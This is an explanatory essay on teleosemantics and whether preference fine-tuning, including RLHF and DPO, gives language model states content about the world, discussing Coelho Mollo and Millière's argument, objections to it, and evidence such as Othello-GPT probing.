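# Does preference fine-tuning give language model states functions that involve the world?

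## What are teleosemantics and preference fine-tuning?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about what makes one thing represent another. According to these theories, what a state represents depends on its functions, or on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Most defenders of these theories explain functions by a history of selection. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training them in which developers make a model more likely to give the responses that judges prefer.

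Coelho Mollo and Millière connect the two subjects in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that preference fine-tuning is a form of selection, and that it can give some of a model's internal states (patterns of activation inside the network that affect its output) the function of carrying information about the world outside language. Their argument is only about content, and they set aside whether a model understands language or has a mind of any sort.

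### What makes a state about something

A thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms, and philosophers use the word "content" for what a thought is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) divides the problem of content into two questions: why some states represent anything at all, and why a state that represents has one particular content rather than another. Any answer has to allow for mistakes. A belief that today is sunny is false on days that aren't sunny, and a state that could never be false would not be a belief of that kind.

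Public symbols seem to get their meaning from interpretation. As Papineau observes in *Teleosemantics* (2016), the sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" means what it does because English speakers connect it with the thought that he did. But that thought needs content too, and if a further thought has to interpret it, the explanation never ends. So some states must have content that doesn't come from an interpreter. Nobody disputes that people can read a language model's output as meaningful, but this does little to settle whether the model's own states have content of this kind.

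Explanations without an interpreter usually start from correlation. Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire whether or not anybody notices. Cells in V1, the primary visual area of the mammalian cortex, respond to edges in the scene before the animal and so carry information about edges. On a very simple theory, a state represents whatever regularly causes it. One problem is that every effect carries information about its cause, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that if every effect were a representation, the notion of representation would no longer explain anything about cognition. They therefore require that, for a state to be a representation, the system must use it for the information it carries.

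The deeper problem is that a crude causal theory can't account for error. On such a theory, a state represents a thing if and only if that thing always causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan has a belief that is usually caused by cats, but on one occasion a small fox causes it. We would naturally say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. On the crude theory, however, foxes are now among the causes, so the content of the state must be something like "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. Any later mistake would widen the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after Jerry Fodor's discussion of it.

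The most frequent cause of a state may not be what the state represents. Papineau gives the hypothetical example of vervet monkeys so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of their eagle alarms. A needless alarm only makes the troop glance up, but a missed eagle may kill a monkey, so the monkeys do well to tolerate many false alarms. On his account, the call still means that an eagle is nearby, even though most of the calls are false. A theory of content needs a standard that a state can fail to meet, even most of the time, and teleosemantics takes that standard from biology.

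### Functions, malfunction and misrepresentation

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The selected-effects theory, the dominant view of biological function, explains the difference by history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. The thumping did not contribute to this, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as a side effect. A trait's function in this sense, or teleofunction, is an effect that selection favoured the trait for and that explains why the trait still exists.

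Because a part's function depends on its history, the part keeps that function even when it can't perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, although internal damage prevents it from secreting any. If the gland's function were simply whatever it is now disposed to do, it could not malfunction in this way. Defenders of selected effects make the same objection to their main rival, Robert Cummins's systemic theory, on which a part's function is its contribution to some activity of the larger system. The standard for malfunction is what earlier glands were selected for doing, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

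A trait can lose a function. Selection favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers do not have the function of flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection. A trait can also have a chain of functions. The heart pumps, which circulates oxygen, which helps keep the animal alive, and all three are in some sense what the heart is for. Papineau, who borrows the idea from Karen Neander, calls pumping the heart's specific function because it is the most immediate of these effects. If oxygen fails to circulate, the heart may still be performing its specific function, since the fault may be in the lungs.

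The selection also doesn't have to be natural selection over many generations. Various theorists have counted learning, conditioning and the spread of cultural items, and Justin Garson would also count processes in which some items persist and others disappear without any copying. But if functions are to explain where content comes from, they cannot rest on intentions, because intentions already have content. This excludes cases like a computer's trackpad, which has the function of moving the cursor because a designer meant it to.

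Functions can explain content. If selection favoured a state because it carried information about some condition, then carrying that information is the state's function, and it can fail to perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of the V1 cells, which natural selection favoured for their connection with actual edges. Later stages of visual processing use the cells' activity to guide behaviour, such as finding food. A cell represents correctly when it fires at an edge and misrepresents when it fires with no edge there. Misrepresentation can occur with the Kanizsa triangle, a figure in which notched discs lead viewers to see the sides of a triangle that nobody has drawn. Responses to missing sides do not help explain why animals have such cells, so missing sides are not part of what the cells represent, as they would be on the crude causal theory.

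Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of this account determines a state's content. Ruth Millikan thinks it is the state's use. On her theory, a producer is the system that makes a representation, and a consumer is the system that uses it. The representation's content is the condition that had to hold when past uses succeeded and so helped preserve consumers of that kind. For example, a frog's visual state makes its tongue snap. Snapping fed earlier frogs only when food was in front of them, so the state represents frog food.

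Fred Dretske begins with indicators, states that occur only when a certain condition holds. An indicator as such cannot be wrong, so he takes a representation to be a state that has the function of indicating a condition, which it may later fail to do. In the cases that interest him most, a state gets this function when, through learning, it comes to control an animal's behavior because of what it indicates.

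### How developers train a language model

Both theories make content depend on history, and the closest thing a language model has to a history is its training. The stages of training are easiest to follow with one example, the question of whether someone standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and two possible answers to it. The first answer, which is correct, is no, because the wall is far too narrow. The second, a popular myth, is yes, and the wall is the only human structure visible from there.

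Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It converts the tokens so far into long lists of numbers and uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable in that context. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training runs of up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

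The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token. Text on the web contains the myth about the wall and also many corrections of it, so after the question a base model will give some probability to a continuation that starts with "yes" and some to one that starts with "no". It may also continue with another quiz question, since questions often come in lists. At this stage, the model succeeds by matching the next token, whether the page repeats the myth or corrects it.

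In the second stage, instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), the model trains on prompts paired with suitable responses. The method is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, and only the text is different. If the data include the question about the wall with the first answer, training makes that answer more probable after that question. Over many thousands of such pairs, the model comes to answer questions where a base model might have continued the list. The second answer isn't used at this stage, because the training data contain only responses to imitate and none to avoid.

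Preference fine-tuning introduces comparison between responses. The classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins by collecting preferences. Developers have the model write several responses to one prompt. Suppose it writes both answers about the wall. A rater (a person who compares or scores responses for training) picks the better one by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. A rater who knows the facts or looks them up will pick the first answer, but one who has always believed the myth may well pick the second. Either way, the dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response.

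Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers use the recorded comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. They adjust it until it tends to give preferred responses higher numbers than rejected ones. If the raters favoured the first answer about the wall, the reward model will come to score it above the second. It will also score responses that no rater has seen, such as an answer about whether the pyramids are visible from the Moon.

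In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes a new response to the question, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Over many rounds, the language model becomes more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the second. At this stage, the raters' judgments affect the language model only through the score.

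Developers also keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and lower the reward as the new model's probabilities move away from the copy's. Without this penalty or a similar restraint, the model can learn to produce strange texts that score well but that no rater would have chosen.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It trains directly on the stored comparison, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other, again relative to the starting model. The model does not have to write anything during this training, so the two answers can come from any source, including other models.

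### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Developers call everything after pre-training "post-training". Papers from two developers of open models show that the stages have partly kept their order, but machines now do much of the judging that people used to do.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through instruction tuning, then DPO, then a further round of reinforcement learning. For many of the DPO pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model, and the rejected response from a much weaker model in the same family, with about a fiftieth as many parameters. Under this rule, the larger model's answer about the Great Wall counts as the better one without anyone reading either answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data contains 125,000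 pairs of this kind, another 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

An experiment in the Olmo paper shows how much the rejected response contributes. When Ettinger and colleagues continued instruction tuning on the preferred responses alone, a development model's average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO, pairing each of the same responses with a weaker, rejected one, the average rose from 70.3 to 72.9. They suspect that the preferred responses were worse than the model's earlier training data, so copying them did harm, but that the contrast within each pair was still a useful signal.

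The last training stage for Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its standard form, which *OLMo-Detect* describes, a fixed rule-based program replaces the learned reward model. For a math problem, the program can compare the model's answer with the known solution. A program could also check the yes-or-no question about the wall against a stored answer, but there is no answer key for a letter of condolence. For general chat, the Olmo team used a language model as judge. The preference stage was still useful. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning followed by verifiable rewards gave a benchmark average of 71.9, and adding DPO between the two raised it to 74.1.

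DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, departs further from the classic procedure. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. When a rule or a software test can check the result, that check can supply the reward. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek no longer uses a reward model that turns human comparisons into a single score. Instead, the model being trained judges its own responses using written rubrics, and the same reinforcement learning also trains it to judge. With a rubric for the Great Wall question, the model might check whether the response denies that the wall is visible and gives the right reason. People still contribute what DeepSeek describes as a minimal set of annotations.

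A final step merges more than ten specialists into a single student, the model that users talk to. The student writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. The student therefore gets its answer about the wall from the probabilities of a specialist, and the specialist, not the student, went through reinforcement learning on rewards. Neither paper covers closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Coelho Mollo and Millière name those laboratories' chatbots when they say that preference tuning typically relies on the choices of human evaluators.

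## How does the argument from preference fine-tuning run?

Coelho Mollo and Millière posted the first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. They rewrote it in 2025, and the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* published it in February 2026.

The title adapts an older puzzle. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He imagined someone who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The entries explain words only with other words, and nothing connects them with the things they stand for. Harnad had in mind programs that follow explicit rules for handling symbols. Language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but like the learner with the dictionary, they learn from text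 alone, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think they face a similar puzzle.

### Referential grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière use "referential grounding" for whatever makes a representation be about something in the world. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both have it, since both are about the city.

They consider four other kinds of grounding and argue that none could solve the puzzle alone, because each connects representations only with other representations. Harnad proposed tying symbols to sensory and motor representations, so that a symbol for football would be linked to the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick. This doesn't explain how the sensory representations come to be about pitches and balls. A word's relations to other words, such as that of "bachelor" to "unmarried", don't connect it to the world either, except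 perhaps for logical words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. Two speakers can settle in conversation which dog they are discussing, but only if their thoughts are already about dogs. The last kind connects a program with a store of facts, as in MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that matched symptoms against rules about blood infections. The stored entries need content as much as the program does, so giving a chatbot a search engine would not by itself make its internal states about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

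Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. First, the state must stand in a suitable causal-informational relation to what it represents, meaning that it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Second, a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they restate the second condition as the requirement that selection favoured the state because carrying the information helped the system to persist or reproduce. They draw both conditions from existing theories of content, including those of Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea, which they think differ mainly in emphasis.

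### The premises

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not number their premises, but their argument from fine-tuning comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. An internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information, and the system uses it accordingly.
2. The internal states of language models carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the text from which the models learn.
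3. Training is a form of selection that can give internal states functions.
4. Preference fine-tuning rewards factual accuracy, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how things are outside language.
5. When fine-tuning rewards accuracy, it selects some internal states because they carry information about the world, which the model uses to produce accurate answers.

Conclusion: some internal states of a model with preference fine-tuning represent things in the world.

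They add that if these states help cause the model's outputs, the outputs are also about the world, whether or not anybody interprets them. Words that ants happen to trace in sand are different, because nothing with content helped make them.

### What text carries about the world

What people write depends on the world they live in. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that even the form of language sometimes follows the order of events, as the three verbs of "Veni, vidi, vici" do. Patterns in how words occur together also reflect regularities in the world that speakers describe. The Great Wall is too narrow to see from the Moon, which is why writers have corrected the myth that it is visible from there. A model trained on their corrections is connected to the wall by a causal chain that runs through what they wrote.

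Every such chain runs through people, but so do many of the chains behind human thought. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and have learned about it from teachers, books and the news, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about quarks and ancient cities. On their view, a language model is one more link in a chain of testimony. Its states depend on people to get their content, but it doesn't follow that they have content only when a person interprets them.

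This comparison works for one subject at a time. Someone who knows uranium only from books has seen metal and felt heat, and the books can explain uranium partly in those terms. A model trained only on text has no more direct contact with any other subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence on other people's contact with the world differs substantially from the biological case. They class the model's states about uranium as non-basic representations, which owe some of their content to other representations. Animals have them too. Shape detectors in the visual system, for example, owe part of their content to edge detectors in the same brain. But in a language model, this content comes ultimately from representations in the heads of the people who wrote the training data.

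The difference doesn't threaten the claim that a model's states carry information. A state carries information about a condition if the two correlate through a causal chain, however many people the chain passes through, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call finding such relations the easiest part of their task. But because so little is required, text carries information about much besides the facts it describes. The myth about the wall is on the web because people believe it, so a model's states may carry information about popular belief as well as about the wall. We can't tell from the causal-informational condition which of these a state represents.

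Some philosophers think that a causal chain is nearly enough for a model's words to refer. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes an argument by Koch that names and certain other terms in a model's output can inherit their reference from the training data. The argument develops Saul Kripke's idea that a name refers to whatever stood at the start of the chain of uses by which speakers passed it on. As the paper describes it, Koch's argument concerns the words a model produces. Coelho Mollo and Millière also want to attribute content to the states inside the model, so they need a standard that a state can fail to meet, and they look for it in the states' functions.

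### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière say it is much more challenging to show that a model's states have the right functions. They think it is widely accepted that training resembles learning, but less clear that it is the relevant kind of selection. Developers choose among designs, which arguably gives a model functions, at least in the way that other artefacts have them. But the main argument relies on the training process, which they say stabilises the roles of the model's internal states.

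Even if training gives states functions, those functions might concern only words, because a model succeeds in pre-training by matching the text, including when the text repeats a myth.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish proximate from ultimate functions. The proximate function of a language model is to predict the next token, and the standard of success for this lies within language. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing things accurately or solving a practical problem. When a model answers the question about the wall, the tokens it produces also describe, rightly or wrongly, what an observer on the Moon could see. If selection favoured some of the model's states because they helped make such descriptions accurate, the standard of success for those states lies outside language.

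The heart has a similar chain of functions, and Papineau counts only the most immediate one, pumping, as its specific function. If a state's content likewise depended on its most immediate function, a language model's states might represent only words, whatever effects the text had. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that the more distant function determines content.

"Next-token prediction" describes base models better than fine-tuned ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model still produces tokens, but success no longer depends on matching an existing text. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think that world-involving functions are easiest to find in preference fine-tuning. They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can produce some of these functions in limited domains.

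### Judges who rank for accuracy alone

The main example is a deliberately simple case of DPO. Developers start with a pre-trained, instruction-tuned model that follows instructions reasonably well but has not been trained specifically for accuracy. Judges then rank its responses solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and DPO makes the more accurate responses more probable.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this process reinforces certain patterns of activation because of how they relate to the world. They do not trace it through a particular answer, but the Great Wall question can illustrate it. Suppose two internal states affect the model's answer before training. One is active when the text concerns something too small to see from the distance in question, and makes "no" more likely. The other is active when the text resembles a popular saying, and makes "yes"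 more likely. The judges prefer the answer that starts with "no", so training strengthens the first state's influence and weakens the second's.

A single pair of answers would not show why the first state had gained more influence, because training might simply have favoured the word "no". But the judges also rank answers about whether a sailor could see a lighthouse from ten miles away, or whether a person could see a bacterium without a microscope. The accurate answer to some of these questions is "yes". A state that carries information about size and distance helps the model give the answer the judges prefer across all of them, while a bias towards "no" helps only on some. If the first state has more influence at the end of training, part of the reason is that it carried information about size and distance, which is what it would take for carrying that information to be the state's function.

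The example also shows how success comes to depend on facts outside language. If the wall had been wide enough to see from the Moon, judges who knew this would have preferred the other answer, and training on the same two texts would have changed the model in the opposite direction.

DPO uses only the recorded preferences, not the wall, so the facts affect training only through their effect on the judges. This is not a problem in the example, since Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate that the judges rank only for truth, and we can suppose that the judges get the facts right. For real models, they claim that preference fine-tuning gives states world-involving functions insofar as the preferences include factual accuracy as an explicit criterion, and perhaps only in the domains where the training has emphasised accuracy. They think that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world,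 but they treat accuracy as the clearest case.

### Why photographs and robot bodies are not enough

Because Coelho Mollo and Millière give weight to training history, they doubt that CLIP has any claim to content, even though it might seem to have a better one than a model that has never processed a picture. CLIP is trained on batches of photographs and captions, and learns to give matching pairs similar vectors. The only success in this training is a correct match, and they see no clear pressure on CLIP's states to carry information about the world beyond what the matching requires.

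They reach a similar verdict about SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body adds nothing to the content of the model's states. RT-2 does receive this kind of training, as it learns to turn images and instructions into robot actions that achieve a goal. They think this training plausibly gives its states new functions that depend on what happens in the physical world.

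The verdict on SayCan follows from the requirement of a selection history. The verdict on CLIP is harder to reconcile with the DPO example. Someone wrote the caption "two dogs on a beach" because there were two dogs on a beach, so the correct match depends on what was in front of the camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that CLIP's training has no clear standard of success beyond the matching task. But by the same reasoning, DPO has no standard beyond agreement with the recorded preferences. If preferences connect DPO's training to the world because judges consulted the facts, it isn't obvious why captions don't connect CLIP's training to the world because their writers looked at the picture.

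One could reply that the judges in the DPO example use truth as a criterion, whereas CLIP's training only pairs things that occur together. But this makes the argument depend on the judges' reasons, and functions that are meant to explain content cannot themselves rest on intentions. A safer reply is that what matters is how closely the recorded choices follow the facts, whatever the judges had in mind. CLIP may then have a better claim to content than Coelho Mollo and Millière allow, but this would not weaken their case for language models.

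### Why a model that makes mistakes can have grounded states

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that whether a state is grounded depends on whether training selected it for its ability to carry information about some aspect of the world, not on how accurate it is. A state selected for that ability has a standard of correctness, which still applies when the state fails to meet it. So a chatbot's states could have the function of carrying information about the facts even though the chatbot still says false things after fine-tuning.

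Suppose the fine-tuned model says that an observer on the Moon could see the Great Wall. If the state that carries information about size was inactive even though the wall is too narrow to see from there, the state failed to perform its function. If the state was active but a later stage of processing didn't use it, the state performed its function and the error came from the later stage. The false answer doesn't imply that the state lacks content in either case.

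By the same reasoning, we cannot infer content from good performance. A model's accuracy might improve because it learned to decline difficult questions, or to imitate the style of an encyclopedia, which tends to go with true sentences. Its answers would then be true more often, though training had not selected any state for carrying information about their subjects. A factual benchmark measures how often the model is right, but to say what its states represent, we would need to know why they have the influence they do. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the most extreme consequence of this view, that a model with the same parameters as a trained one, but no training history, would have no referential grounding.

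### Grindrod's objection

In a 2024 article on language models and linguistic intentionality, Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too small a part of training to determine whether a model has "intentionality", the philosophers' term for being about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière quote Grindrod as finding it odd that "a relatively marginal procedure" should make this difference when it isn't the reason language models are so impressive.

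Preference fine-tuning can use very little data. Olmo 3 was pre-trained on trillions of tokens and later fine-tuned on a few hundred thousand preference pairs. A base model can already write fluent text on almost any subject. If its states were about nothing, it would be surprising if such a brief adjustment changed that.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that Grindrod conflates two questions. They claim that preference fine-tuning can give internal states a world-involving standard of correctness, not that it explains what makes language models impressive. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without such states. A training procedure can change what counts as success for a model even if it adds little to the model's abilities.

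This seems right as an answer to the objection in the form they quote. If a theory explains content by history, we shouldn't expect content to increase with the quality of the output. The objection also depends on the assumption that a model has content only if it has been fine-tuned. Coelho Mollo and Millière aren't committed to that, since they suggest that instruction tuning, and in some domains even pre-training, might produce world-involving functions on its own. Grindrod's description of fine-tuning as marginal has also become less accurate since 2024. Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, though this is partly due to training on problems with checkable answers rather than on preferences.

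But the size of the procedure may matter for another reason, which the reply doesn't address. A state's teleofunction has to explain why the state is still there. Suppose that pre-training has already produced the state that carries information about size and distance, because the state helps to predict text, and that fine-tuning hardly changes it. The state would then have survived fine-tuning whether or not it helped with accuracy, so it is hard to see how fine-tuning could have given it the function of carrying information about the world.

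Defenders of the argument can answer that a trait may acquire a new function without changing much. Selection now maintains the penguin's flippers for swimming rather than flight. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to mean something like this when they say that states which help a model give true answers "persist through this further training" because of the information they carry. But a state has been selected for, rather than merely left in place, only if the training could have weakened it or reduced its influence on the output, and its usefulness for accuracy prevented this. Whether this happens in real models depends on what preference fine-tuning changes inside them.

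### Which premises need testing

The least doubtful of the five premises is that a model's states carry information about the world. Each of the other four could be false even if the rest were true.

The claim that training is selection needs to be tested against theories of function, because training adjusts a single model's parameters in small steps, and nothing in that process obviously corresponds to one organism leaving more offspring than another. Whether preference fine-tuning rewards accuracy is partly an empirical question about raters and reward models. Raters can believe a popular myth, and a rater in a hurry may prefer whichever answer sounds more confident.

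Premise 5, that fine-tuning selects states because they carry information about the world, does not follow from those two claims. Training that rewards accurate answers could produce them by strengthening a cautious style. It could also strengthen a state that carries information about size and distance and, just as reliably, about what raters tend to approve of. It would then be unclear which information the state was selected to carry.

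Finally, the two conditions for representation leave out details on which Dretske and Millikan disagree. For instance, Millikan's theory requires a consumer, and it isn't obvious what the consumer of a language model's internal states would be.

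## Does predicting the next token already give internal states functions?

Pre-training shapes a model's internal states before preference fine-tuning begins. If some of those states already have functions that involve the world, fine-tuning is not the only source of content and may not be necessary for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's second, more tentative argument is that pre-training alone gives some states such functions.

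For the argument to work, pre-training must give states teleofunctions, and at least some of these must involve the world. The first condition doesn't guarantee the second, because a state could have a teleofunction and still represent only words.

### Whether pre-training gives states any functions

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training meets the condition that teleosemantics places on representation. They compare training to evolution. Weights (most of a network's parameters) that reduce prediction error tend to stay, as do traits that make an organism fitter. One important difference they see is that mutations are random, while the training algorithm moves the weights toward lower error. They don't think this matters here, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

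A theory of function may require selection to involve more than a goal, but if we assume for now that pre-training is a form of selection, some functions are easy to find. After the words "I ate these", a model should make "apples" more probable than "apple". Researchers have located states for grammatical number by editing them and checking whether the model's choice of words changes. Such a state helps the model predict the noun, which is presumably why training developed it. But it can perform this function whether or not anybody ate an apple, because the goal of pre-training is a low prediction error, which depends only on tokens. The comparison with evolution therefore supports the claim that some states have functions, but not that those functions involve the world.

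### The case for functions about text only

Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, argued that language models such as GPT-3 cannot understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. He thought chatbots might understand them, since a medical chatbot, for example, may have functions that concern its users' illnesses. His reasoning about understanding also applies to content. If training selects only for success with words, it is hard to see how a state could acquire the function of carrying information about anything else. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, endorses the point and mentions that Butlin has since modified his position, but does not describe the change.

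Grindrod adds a thought experiment in which developers train a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would plausibly still become good at predicting the next token and could write new text in the same patterns. Grindrod concludes that learning to predict tokens is not the kind of learning that produces functions that involve the world.

Grindrod's example shows that predicting tokens is not enough by itself to produce functions that involve the world. But a state's function depends on what actually happened in training, and a model trained on English has a different history from one trained on the invented language, even if the algorithm is the same. A rat has nothing to learn from a light that comes on in its cage at random, but if the light regularly comes on just before food arrives, the same learning mechanism may give some state in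 the rat's brain the function of indicating food. So the example leaves open whether tracking the world helps a model to predict English.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives an example in which the most probable text is false. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while hardly anybody hears of it and nobody retrains the model. People keep completing the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does the model. The model is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to produce the most probable next token.

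Williams decides which task the model has by looking at what stabilised its dispositions during training, an approach he takes from Nicholas Shea. Pre-training checks predictions only against the actual text, so it would not have penalised the model for a probable but false continuation. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text.

This seems right about the model as a whole, but it doesn't follow that the model's parts have functions only about text. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but on Millikan's theory the frog's visual state represents food, not offspring. Similarly, a model might predict text using a state that carries information about capitals. Williams accepts this possibility. He suggests that a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography might start from the actual capital and then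 adjust its answer away from the truth. If the model has a state whose function is to carry information about capitals, then after the move to Kraków the state misrepresents Poland, even though it leads to a successful prediction.

Pre-training still depends on the facts. If Kraków had been the capital all along, people would have written "Kraków", and pre-training would have produced a model that predicts it. The argument from fine-tuning relies on the same kind of dependence. But the example does show that when people write something false, pre-training produces a model that predicts what they wrote.

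Mallory makes a more detailed case for functions about text in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*. An embedding is the vector a network uses to encode a word. Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to one algorithm for making embeddings and concludes that they are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe something and direct what happens next. According to Mallory, embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear.

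The algorithm is Word2Vec, which trains a small network to predict missing words from the words around them. It gives each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. Nothing in such a system could stand for the situation a particular passage describes. A language model also starts with one vector for each token, but it then modifies these vectors layer by layer using the surrounding text. Mallory's conclusion may therefore be correct for Word2Vec's embeddings but not for the later layers of a language model.

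*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes more broadly that the activations of pre-trained language models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together. It also argues that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs, as expressed in text and annotations, so even a fine-tuned model's states would not represent the facts those beliefs are about. Whether the claim about pre-training is correct depends on what a state must carry information about to improve prediction.

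### Compression and the hidden causes of text

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that good prediction favours states that track the world. They start from the connection between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability of *p*, a coding scheme based on the model can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The compressed length of a whole text is the sum of the bits for all its tokens. Pre-training minimises this sum, up to a constant factor, a result that Coelho Mollo and Millière credit to Delétang and colleagues (2024). Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

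A model has a limited number of parameters, so it benefits from storing information compactly. Suppose the training text states the capitals of 200 countries in 1,000 different wordings each. A model could memorise all 200,000 sentences, or it could store 200 country-capital pairs and 1,000 sentence patterns, only 1,200 items in total. The difference grows with the number of ways to express each fact, which is enormous in a natural language. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training therefore puts strong pressure on a model to develop states that track latent variables, the underlying factors that a text's wording depends on. For text about the world, they say, these factors include the state of the world.

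The economy of storing 200 pairs doesn't determine what the pairs are about. They are useful for prediction because they summarise what people write. If nearly all writers made the same mistake about a capital, the most economical store would contain that mistake. A writer's beliefs are among the factors underlying a text, so a state that tracks common belief may be as useful for prediction as one that tracks the fact.

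Tracking the facts does have an advantage where writers disagree. People who know a fact agree because of it, while people who don't know it often make different mistakes. A state that tracks the fact could help to predict all the well-informed writers, and a separate state that tracks how well informed the writer is could help with the rest. On a subject with a popular myth, such as the Great Wall, the model also has to track the myth, because the people who believe it all make the same mistake. So the compression argument gives some reason to expect some states to carry information about the world because doing so helped with prediction, but the reason is stronger for some subjects than for others.

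Experimental evidence also suggests that learning to predict leads networks to track hidden causes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe a study in which Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on sequences of symbols from artificial sources. Each source moved between several hidden states and emitted symbols with probabilities that depended on its current state. The networks received only the symbols, but they developed activations whose geometry matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the source's hidden states. The activations also carried information about symbols beyond the next one.

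The symbols in this study were as meaningless as the words of Grindrod's invented language, but the networks still came to carry information about the process that produced the symbols. For English text, that process includes people and, through them, much of what they write about.

### Othello-GPT

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, and the captured discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour several times in a game, but a record of the moves does not include these changes.

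The network, Othello-GPT, received lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3" and learned to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. It came to assign high probability to legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Li and colleagues also excluded one of the four opening moves from a training set, which left out a quarter of the possible games. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the network did equally well on the excluded games.

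Li and colleagues trained probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small, separate network that takes the activations of the network under study as input and predicts something from them, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one wrong square per board. This alone doesn't show that Othello-GPT uses the information. Its activations might only record the moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could then compute the board from that record.

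Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations and observed the effect on the predictions. According to *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a blog post about the study, they searched for changes that would make the probes output a slightly different position. After the change, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, even though it had received the same list of moves. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach.

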